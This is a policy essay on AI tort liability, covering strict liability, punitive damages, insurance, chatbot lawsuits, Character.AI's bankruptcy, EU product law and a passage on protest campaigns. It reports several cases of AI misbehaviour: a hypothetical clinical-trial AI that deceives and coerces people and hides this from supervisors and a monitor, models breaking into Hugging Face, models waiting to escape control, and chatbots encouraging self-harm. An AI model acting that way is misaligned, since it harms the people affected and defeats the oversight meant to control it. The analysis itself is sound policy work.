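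Judges are reluctant to add to the category of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, also excludes any activity in common usage, so the more companies build dangerous models, the harder it becomes to argue that building them is abnormally dangerous. A legislature could set all these limits aside.

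The best argument for strict liability is that it would give developers a reason to look for precautions that don't exist yet, since nobody yet knows how to make the most powerful models safe. Suppose the standard tests reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. Under negligence, a company that runs them probably owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, so liability gives it no reason to do more. Under strict liability, it would still owe $20 million on average, and would gain by spending up to that much to remove the remaining risk.

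Ramakrishnan objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models do while capturing only part of the good. A medical model might save many lives and occasionally make a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay for every such mistake, it might make the model refuse to answer, and patients would lose more than they gained. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy doesn't change what the company gains from each answer, so the company would still have a reason to block risky ones.

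Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about everyday mistakes. Strict liability looks more attractive for a few very dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Even there, a law would have to make awkward distinctions, such as between a model that can attack a power grid and one that can find weaknesses in software, an ability that defenders also need.

### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

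None of these rules deals with a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion is about to release a model with a hidden fault. The fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $50 million accident, an expected loss of $500,000.

Under strict liability the company would pay for the accident in full, but it could pay only $20 billion after the catastrophe, so that risk costs it $2 million on average. It therefore has reason to spend at most $2.5 million on removing a fault that costs society about $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court might award.

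Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks too large to insure, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Punitive damages are sums above the victim's loss. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil wants them to "pull forward" the payments that nobody could collect after a catastrophe, so that developers pay when a smaller accident happens.

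In the example, the accident happens once in every 100 releases of this kind. To bear an expected loss of $1 billion per release, the company must therefore pay $100 billion in punitive damages when the accident happens, on top of the $50 million it owes the victims. In general, the punitive award equals the expected loss from the catastrophe divided by the chance of the accident.

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI system monitoring it. A hundred people fall ill and lose $100,000 each. If the jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it adds $2 billion to the award, or $20 million per victim. For simplicity, this sum leaves out the chance that no accident would have happened. If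 such an accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of happening, the added sum would have to be $20 billion for the company to bear the whole risk.

American courts would not make such an award today. They require proof of malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely be ten or more times the victims' loss. Punitive damages of nine times a $50 million loss would be $450 million, which adds only $4.5 million to the company's expected costs. Weil thinks judges could change these rules but probably won't, since the economists Polinsky and Shavell urged something similar decades ago without success. He puts more hope in legislation, though he concedes that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always do so to limit liability. He replies that a government willing to consider a pause should find it less drastic to make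 companies pay for their risks.

### Who could pay $100 billion

The company in the example couldn't pay $100 billion either. It would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, so its expected payment for the accident would be $200 million, a fifth of what it should bear. That is still about 80 times as much as it expected to pay without punitive damages, so Weil's scheme would help substantially even if the company could never pay the full amount.

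Tort liability would also restrain rich companies more than poor ones. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth trillions of dollars and might be able to pay $100 billion. A start-up that trained an equally dangerous model would have much less to lose, and a large company could put its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance is meant to prevent this. An insurer that agreed to cover the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion, since it would expect to pay out once in every 100 releases. The company would have to pay the premium before the release, and could reduce it by fixing the fault.

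However, insurers don't sell policies that large. Weil puts the usual limit at around $10 billion. The table shows how this limit affects the example when the chance of the small accident varies and everything else stays the same.

| Chance of the small accident | Small accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed | Largest catastrophe that $10 billion of cover could account for |
|---|---|---|---|
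| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | $100 billion |

Weil acknowledges that the scheme works well only when there are many small accidents for every catastrophe. Some states, including California and New York, generally forbid insurance against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

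Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability is worse than negligence when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. For example, a firm with assets below $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. The cautious way carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable way a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the firm, so it picks the more profitable way. Under negligence, it might escape liability by being careful, which gives it a reason to choose the cautious way. The argument is sound if juries can tell which precautions were reasonable. Weil's punitive damages would also favor the cautious way, because the riskier one would bring a larger award after a small accident, but only as long as the firm could pay the difference.

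### Whether small accidents would come first

The scheme depends on accidents that are serious enough for someone to sue and small enough for the company to pay. Filan worries that a very capable model might behave well until it could do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that some dangerous models will have narrow or short-term goals, as in the clinical trial, so the risk of being caught later won't deter them, and that others will try to escape human control too early and fail. He argues that the scheme can work without companies seeing many such accidents, as long as they expect that one is likely to happen before any catastrophe.

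Events in the summer of 2026 give this reply some support. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without causing a disaster, and victims of such break-ins could in principle sue. But these events show only that some current models get caught. Better models may be better at avoiding detection, in which case small accidents would become rarer while the possible catastrophe grew. Weil concedes that governments will need other policies if small accidents are unlikely.

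A company might also prevent the small accidents but leave the large danger in place. In the clinical trial case, it could stop the model from lying to patients without fixing whatever made it willing to deceive people. To prevent this, Weil would have courts base punitive damages on how much the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halved the chance of the accident would also have halved the chance of the catastrophe, the company should pay the full $100 billion. If they would have reduced the chance of catastrophe by only 5%, it should pay far less, perhaps a tenth of that amount.

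This rule is good because it gives companies less reason to spend money on cosmetic fixes. But it doesn't make them pay for dangers that aren't associated with smaller accidents, and it requires the jury to estimate another difficult number.

Companies could also suppress the lawsuits by settling before judgment, as happens with most tort claims. People who had lost $50 million between them would probably accept $1 billion, and the company would gladly pay it to avoid a $100 billion judgment. If the chance of facing such a claim were 1%, settling would reduce the company's expected cost from $1 billion to $10 million. Weil has suggested giving some of the punitive damages to someone other than the victims. That would avoid giving the victims an enormous windfall, but it would make them even more willing to settle. A law would probably need to let a public official object to settlements.

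### How a jury would estimate the risk

A jury in the example would have to decide that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000. The award would rise to $1 trillion if the jury chose 1 in 1,000 and fall to $10 billion if it chose 1 in 100,000. AI researchers' estimates span an even wider range.

Weil expects each side to bring experts, as they do in other technical cases. He argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they don't err consistently in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. That would be right if companies could pay any award, but when they can't, erratic juries weaken the scheme even if they are right on average. Suppose half of all juries awarded $10 billion and half $190 billion. The average award would be $100 billion, but the company worth $20 billion would pay only $15 billion on average. If every jury awarded $100 billion, it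 would pay $20 billion.

His stronger argument is that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, and a jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. A regulator has to decide earlier and with less evidence. However, regulators often need only a rough estimate. An official can require a $1 million test without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but a punitive award based on the first figure would be a hundred times larger than one based on the second.

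Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, tries to avoid the problem with a fixed formula. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly and escapes control. Hanson, an economist who thinks this unlikely in the near term, wanted a policy that would be useful if the danger was high and cheap if it was low. He would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with damages of

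D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that legislators choose, and N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people deliberately, had careless supervisors, had changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

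The jury would only have to count the signs, which would make awards easier to predict. But the results depend heavily on F. If H is $50 million, M is $10 million and seven of the signs are present, the company owes $7.7 billion when F is 2 and $131 billion when F is 3. Weil calls the formula fairly arbitrary and doubts that every sign deserves equal weight. Several signs are also matters of degree, so juries would still have a lot to argue about. He would welcome a better formula, and thinks a legislature could write one into law if anyone found it.

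A tax on risk would avoid juries. If officials could tell that the release in the example carried an expected loss of $1 billion, they could charge the company $1 billion before the release. The company would pay a sum it can afford, and nobody would have to wait for an accident. But Weil says nobody can measure the risk so early. A carbon tax can charge by the ton because each ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers alike. An insurance premium comes closer to a tax on risk, since the insurer has a reason to find out how careful the developer is.

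### Companies that do not believe in the danger

Liability restrains only companies that think they may have to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies that release the most are those that have most badly underestimated the risk. Weil relies on insurers to solve this. A company could release a dangerous model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to set aside enough money for the damages, so the decision would no longer rest solely with the most optimistic developer.

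Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price, though they are more cautious than companies in a race. van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers may be unable or unwilling to cover such uncertain risks, and usually cap their coverage. If no insurer would write a policy, the insurance requirement would become a ban for all but the richest companies. A response to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, at first took the idea for a near-total ban on advanced AI but came to prefer it to a pause. It would require the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

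### Centrepiece or stopgap

Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should be a stopgap until regulation is in place, and should support regulation after that.

Weil favors liability mainly because developers understand their models better than officials do. He would therefore let developers choose their precautions and hold them liable if they choose badly. He argues that regulators are good at enforcing methods that already work, but AI safety needs new ones. If Congress does pass safety rules, he wants it to say expressly that complying with them doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

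Weil also rejects Congress's approach to nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. A cap may be reasonable for reactors, because engineers know how to make them safe, but for AI it would remove the liability that Weil wants developers to worry about.

van der Merwe and colleagues agree that lawsuits have some advantages. Courts can adapt to new facts case by case, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. But a lawsuit can take years, and courts develop new doctrine only when somebody brings a suitable case and doesn't settle. If AI may be able to automate AI research within a year or two, judges are unlikely to work out the rules in time. Weil's answer is that legislators can announce the rules before anyone is hurt, which is true, but it gives up much of the advantage of not having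 to wait for a new law.

Ramakrishnan's later article adds the more serious objection that a developer that investigates a danger creates documents that victims can use against it. The threat of lawsuits therefore discourages research that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants officials or independent experts to make sure that companies look for dangers. Strict liability solves only part of this problem. Victims would no longer need the documents to prove carelessness, but under Weil's scheme they would still want them to prove how large the risk was.

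The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A company couldn't release a model without the compulsory insurance, and it couldn't buy that insurance until an agency had estimated the worst harm the model could do. This would work like a licence, except that an insurer would decide whether the model is safe enough. Weil also accepts that liability won't fund safety research that benefits everyone, stop foreign governments from stealing models or work well if the state takes over the companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues have the better argument about the largest risks, because few accidents might precede a catastrophe and insurers can offer little cover. Weil's view is much stronger for harms that a company can afford to pay for.

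### When liability reaches training

Liability usually affects deployment because most models injure nobody until people use them. A company can train a very dangerous model and owe nothing as long as the model stays secure and injures no one. Releasing the model exposes the company to claims, so the company has the most reason to be careful at release.

A company may be liable for accidents that happen before it releases a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm, which then escapes and damages millions of machines. A company could also be liable if it guarded its model so badly that criminals stole it, or after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Negligence law can cover all of these cases, while product liability generally can't.

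The prospect of damages can also discourage training indirectly, because a company that doubts it could afford to release a model has less reason to spend billions of dollars training it. This deterrent is weaker if the model is valuable even without a release, for example because it can help build the next one. Weil's framework would address this by treating training itself as abnormally dangerous and by requiring insurance before it starts, based on the capabilities the developer expects the model to have.

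Even then, developers would not pay for every danger they create by training models. Weil gives the example of a Meta model whose published weights help Chinese laboratories catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something unsafe. The victims could sue OpenAI, but no court would make Meta pay for speeding up the race.

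## What AI lawsuits and liability laws have done so far

Nearly all the injury lawsuits against AI developers in the United States concern people who talked to chatbots, many of them teenagers. Families who sue for compensation for a death or injury have to show that the chatbot caused it. State attorneys general also sue, mostly under consumer protection law, and can usually win fines and court orders by proving that a company misled the public, without showing that its product caused any particular death.

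### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the best-known early case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. According to the lawsuit, he had fallen in love with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to artificial characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them. Her claims included negligence, strict product liability, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

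In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether it describes a legal wrong, so the ruling did not decide what had caused Setzer's death. But it did help with some of the obstacles to suing an AI company. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the chatbots expressed. She also found that the company had a duty of care, because by releasing the app it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to call it speech at that point.

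In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. Goldman argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that discussing an app's defects requires discussing its output. The first point is hard to answer, but the second is weaker because a missing age check is easy to describe without quoting any conversations. Goldman replies that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring age checks online, but the Supreme Court undercut that argument a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires them on pornographic sites.

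The most important part of the ruling for developers of frontier models was that Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, since it had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI's model. Goldman worries that any company that supplies a model could then be strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it, and would stop supplying models. That would restrain deployment, but it would also favor the few companies that can build both the model and the app.

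No higher court will review the ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Other judges may follow her reasoning but are not bound by it.

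### The families suing OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They say that ChatGPT was a defective product, that it gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about dangers it knew of. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company denies that ChatGPT caused the death and blames Raine's "misuse" of it, noting that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help.

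The terms-of-service argument looks weak, since a company with so many teenage users can surely foresee that some will break that rule. The causation argument is more serious. A jury would have to decide whether Raine would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, and OpenAI's lawyers can point to much in his history to argue that he would not have.

Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Another case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in a California state court, which later consolidated the case with a dozen others, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI tried to have the federal case thrown out as a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on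 family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He decided only that the two cases could proceed at the same time. Adams's case is still unusually important because she was not the one using the chatbot, and most victims of a large AI accident would not be users either.

The claims have since widened. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation, announced three more suits. One is from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died by suicide. They say OpenAI alerted nobody. Besides damages, they want children's access to ChatGPT restricted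 until its safety has been independently verified, which would amount to a licensing rule for users under 18 (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

OpenAI now faces dozens of private lawsuits, but more than 15 months after the Raines sued, no jury is known to have found it liable for a death.

### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits in their state courts. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how safe ChatGPT is and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably endangering the health or safety of the community. States also used the nuisance argument against opioid makers. Many companies settled, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a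 $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they also want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal data that they say it collected unlawfully from minors.

The eight states suing OpenAI also want courts to bar it from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. This is the only demand in these cases that would directly restrict the development of more capable models. Judges normally fit an order to the wrong they have found, and a ban on self-improving models has little to do with misleading parents about a chatbot. The states also cite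 cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which might partly connect the ban to their claims. Even then, a state judge would have to decide what it means to "ensure" alignment, which researchers can't agree on. The demand is more likely to influence a settlement than to appear in a judgment.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had introduced age-specific protections and would keep improving them, but conceded that no system is perfect. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* also reports that OpenAI wants to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry. The states have not yet proved their allegations in court.

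States have also sued Character.AI. Kentucky says the company's chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and Pennsylvania says they posed as doctors.

### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the largest change. In October 2025, while Garcia's case and others were pending, it announced that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and stop them having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said he had never seen a company take responsibility this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The families' lawyers also praised the company's safety measures when they announced the settlement.

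OpenAI's record is less clear. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s after the Raines sued, but relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health a month later. It has also added parental controls and reminders to take a break.

The lawsuits were probably a major cause of these changes, but regulators, legislators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time. The changes all concern who may use a chatbot and what it may talk about, and none limited the training of more capable models. OpenAI did not attribute its September halt in frontier training to a lawsuit.

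Character.AI stopped building its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run, and instead adapted models that other developers had published. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a declaration to the bankruptcy court in which the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, described this as a way to cut costs. If lawsuits contributed to the decision, they did so by adding to the company's expenses.

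### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed its high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. The costs look like the bigger problem, since the company would have been losing money even if nobody had sued. Bot Mutiny reports that it spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

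The Character.AI case is a small real example of a defendant that may be unable to pay its victims in full. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Its bankruptcy filing listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, according to Global News' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, will sell some assets to Disney for $20M*.

Character.ai found two buyers at an auction on 1 December. A new company called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of Character.ai's own legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, so the two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash.

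Nobody outside the case knows how much of this will reach injured users. In a bankruptcy, secured lenders are paid first, then the costs of the case, including lawyers' fees and the bills for running the business in the meantime. People with injury claims usually rank with the ordinary unsecured creditors, who share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. As an illustration, if the first two groups took $10 million and the unsecured claims came to $70 million, each unsecured creditor would get about 50 cents on the dollar. The first two groups may well take more than $10 million, since the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

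*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Claimants would not be able to pursue the buyer for the rest of their claims, and the buyer would generally be responsible only for what the chatbots do after the sale. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, called the sale a "guise to eviscerate legal liability and consumer protections" (quoted in Ryan, 2026, *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats*). Tong is right about the effect on past victims, but without a buyer the company would have closed the platform, which would probably have left less money for everyone it owed.

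Tong and 41 other attorneys general also object to the transfer of users' private conversations. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The court planned to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the attorneys general asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). A committee representing the unsecured creditors is investigating and has subpoenaed Character.AI's former chief executive, who now works for Disney (Zigterman, 2026, *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*).

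The families who settled in January may do better than later claimants, because Google was a party to their settlements and can easily pay its share. How the companies divided the cost is confidential. Suing a rich supplier can help when the developer can't pay, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may have been worth more to the families than anything she said about Character.AI. But it doesn't help if even the richest company involved can't cover the damage.

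### Who will write the rules

Congress could make such lawsuits easier or harder to win, and the White House wants to limit them. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and to stop states from penalising developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully. It also warned against open-ended liability in rules to protect children. Under this framework, states could still have enforced general laws against fraud and deception, so most of the October claims would probably have survived. Claims that ChatGPT helped someone plan a shooting would have been more likely to fail.

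The framework is only a set of recommendations, and Congress has not enacted it. It has also left two opposing Senate bills unpassed:

- The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue over defective designs and missing warnings.
- The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their model and a client comes to harm. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and what it can't do.

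Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin and Lummis are retiring, so other senators would have to reintroduce them. The RISE Act's bargain is reasonable for an ordinary medical mistake, because the doctor remains responsible, but it would be a poor model for harms that no professional could catch.

Attempts to override state law have also failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The attorneys general who sued in October therefore "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules" (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

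California has gone furthest in helping plaintiffs. Since January 2026, its law AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. That could matter a great deal if an agent attacks somebody's computers without instructions. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by violations sue for at least $1,000 per violation. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) credits the lawsuits with prompting California's politicians to act on chatbot safety.

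Other states have considered rules aimed more directly at dangerous models. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable to people who weren't using their AI system if the system did something that would be negligent or an intentional wrong if a human did it. The bill is close to what Weil wants, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, took the opposite approach. It would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would qualify if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. A shield like this gets the incentives backwards, because a developer would remain liable if its carelessness killed one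 person but not if it killed a hundred.

### The European Union's product law

The European Union has replaced a proposed law on AI liability with a broader law on products. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October.

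The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and, according to its official text, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or over the internet, and its recitals include AI systems as software. A European family in the Raines' position would therefore not have to argue about whether a new chatbot is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

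Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. It also stops countries from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries, which the old rules allowed.

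The directive protects injured users more strongly than the laws most Americans have, but it would do less to restrain frontier development. A company can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be true of the failures that worry researchers most. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses, so a power company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent wrecked its systems. Like American product liability law, the directive also excludes models that a developer keeps for its own use.

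### From individual injuries to catastrophes

The American cases show that liability can change how companies treat individual users, even without a verdict. Character.AI stopped allowing one category of conversations with minors as its legal exposure grew. OpenAI has another reason to take the suits seriously, because it is preparing to go public and investors dislike unpredictable legal costs.

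But the amounts are small for a frontier developer. If 50 families each won $20 million from OpenAI, it would owe $1 billion. That would hurt, but investors value the company at hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would have little reason to stop training larger models.

The cases also give only limited support to Weil's hope that small accidents will make developers fix larger dangers. An age limit might have prevented some of these deaths, but it would not help with a model that escapes its developer's control. Training models not to encourage delusions is more relevant to that danger, because a chatbot that tells people whatever they want to hear is not behaving as its developer intended. But a company could fix that fault and still not know how to control a much more capable agent.

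No court in the main cases has had to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, decide whether training a powerful model is abnormally dangerous, or make a developer pay for a disaster that might have happened but didn't. A claim by Hugging Face over the break-in by OpenAI's models would come much closer to testing these questions, because the victim was an outsider, the models acted without instructions, and the developer could afford to pay.

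## What protests have achieved against other technologies

Governments seldom restrain a profitable technology unless somebody presses them to, for example through lawsuits or public protest. Protesters have campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear power, nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals, and governments later restrained all four to some degree. It is hard to say how much of that restraint the protesters caused.

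### Counterfactual influence

Harrison measures a campaign by its counterfactual influence, meaning the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. If a ban had a 70% chance with protests and a 40% chance without them, the protests' influence was 30 percentage points. Once the ban has happened, the chance that the protests caused it is higher, at 30/70 or about 43%, assuming they could only have helped.

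Harrison originally subtracted the probability without protests from 100%, which would make the protests' influence 60 points in this example. A reader, Jobst Heitzig, objected that an event wasn't certain beforehand just because it later happened. Harrison corrected the definition, but the mistake is easy to repeat because successful campaigns tend to look inevitable afterwards.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. A scandal may bring people onto the streets and also frighten ministers, who would have acted even without the protests. People also remember successful campaigns more than failed ones. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have mattered, so the list can't show how often protests succeed. It leaves out France, for example, where large crowds marched against nuclear power in the 1970s and the state built more than 50 reactors anyway. One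 commenter on Harrison's study pointed out that successes can also be overlooked, because a technology stopped early may look as though it was doomed from the start.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

The European campaign against GM crops is the best-documented case, and Harrison studied it in far more depth than the others. Activists had been organising since the 1980s but had no success for years. The European Union approved 18 GM products between October 1991 and October 1998, according to FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005).

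Public opinion began to turn against GM food in 1996 and 1997. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. American GM soybeans started arriving in European ports later that year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Mad cow disease and Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but Harrison counts them as trigger events, which bring many people into a protest movement. Campaigners were ready to use these events. *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (Devos, Reheul and colleagues, 2006) recounts that campaigners blockaded shipments in 1996 because suppliers would not keep GM and ordinary crops apart.

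Surveys show that European opinion turned against GM food in the late 1990s, though less sharply than the usual figures suggest. Those figures count only respondents with a clear and consistent position. Among them, Gaskell (2000) found in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, opponents rose from 39% to 53% between 1996 and 1999, with increases from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Among all respondents, opponents rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. This fall in support may have been enough to weaken GM food's political backing, because few politicians will defend a product with so little public support.

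Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, prefers to call the food scares catalysts rather than trigger events, because a sizeable majority of Europeans already thought agricultural biotechnology harmful before the scares, and most of those people wanted stricter rules. This seems right, and it matters for anyone hoping to copy the campaign, because a shocking event can make people act on a worry they already have but may do little where they have none.

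In the second stage, from 1997, governments began to act on their own. Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM maize that the EU had just approved, using a European law that let a country provisionally restrict an approved product if it had new safety concerns. Gaskell reports that a small British supermarket chain, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, promised to sell no GM ingredients, and that bigger chains followed, mostly to protect their competitive position. Shoppers in Gaskell's focus groups took this as proof that the food had been unsafe all along.

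The supermarkets were an unusually good target. Schurman (2004), in *Fighting "frankenfoods,"* argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the movement's success. Stephan explains that a few large retailers dominated European food sales and feared boycotts, while farming, seed and grain companies were small and numerous enough to make separate GM-free supply chains easy to set up. Campaigners only had to persuade the shops between Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and its eventual customers, not Monsanto itself.

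The third stage began in June 1999, when a group of governments declared that they would accept no new GM crops until the EU had rewritten its rules. Devos and colleagues count six: Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. This became known as a de facto moratorium because they passed no formal ban on new crops. The EU denied that the moratorium existed when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO's panel found that it had lasted from June 1999 to at least August 2003, and that none of the national bans rested on an adequate risk assessment. Approvals resumed in 2004.

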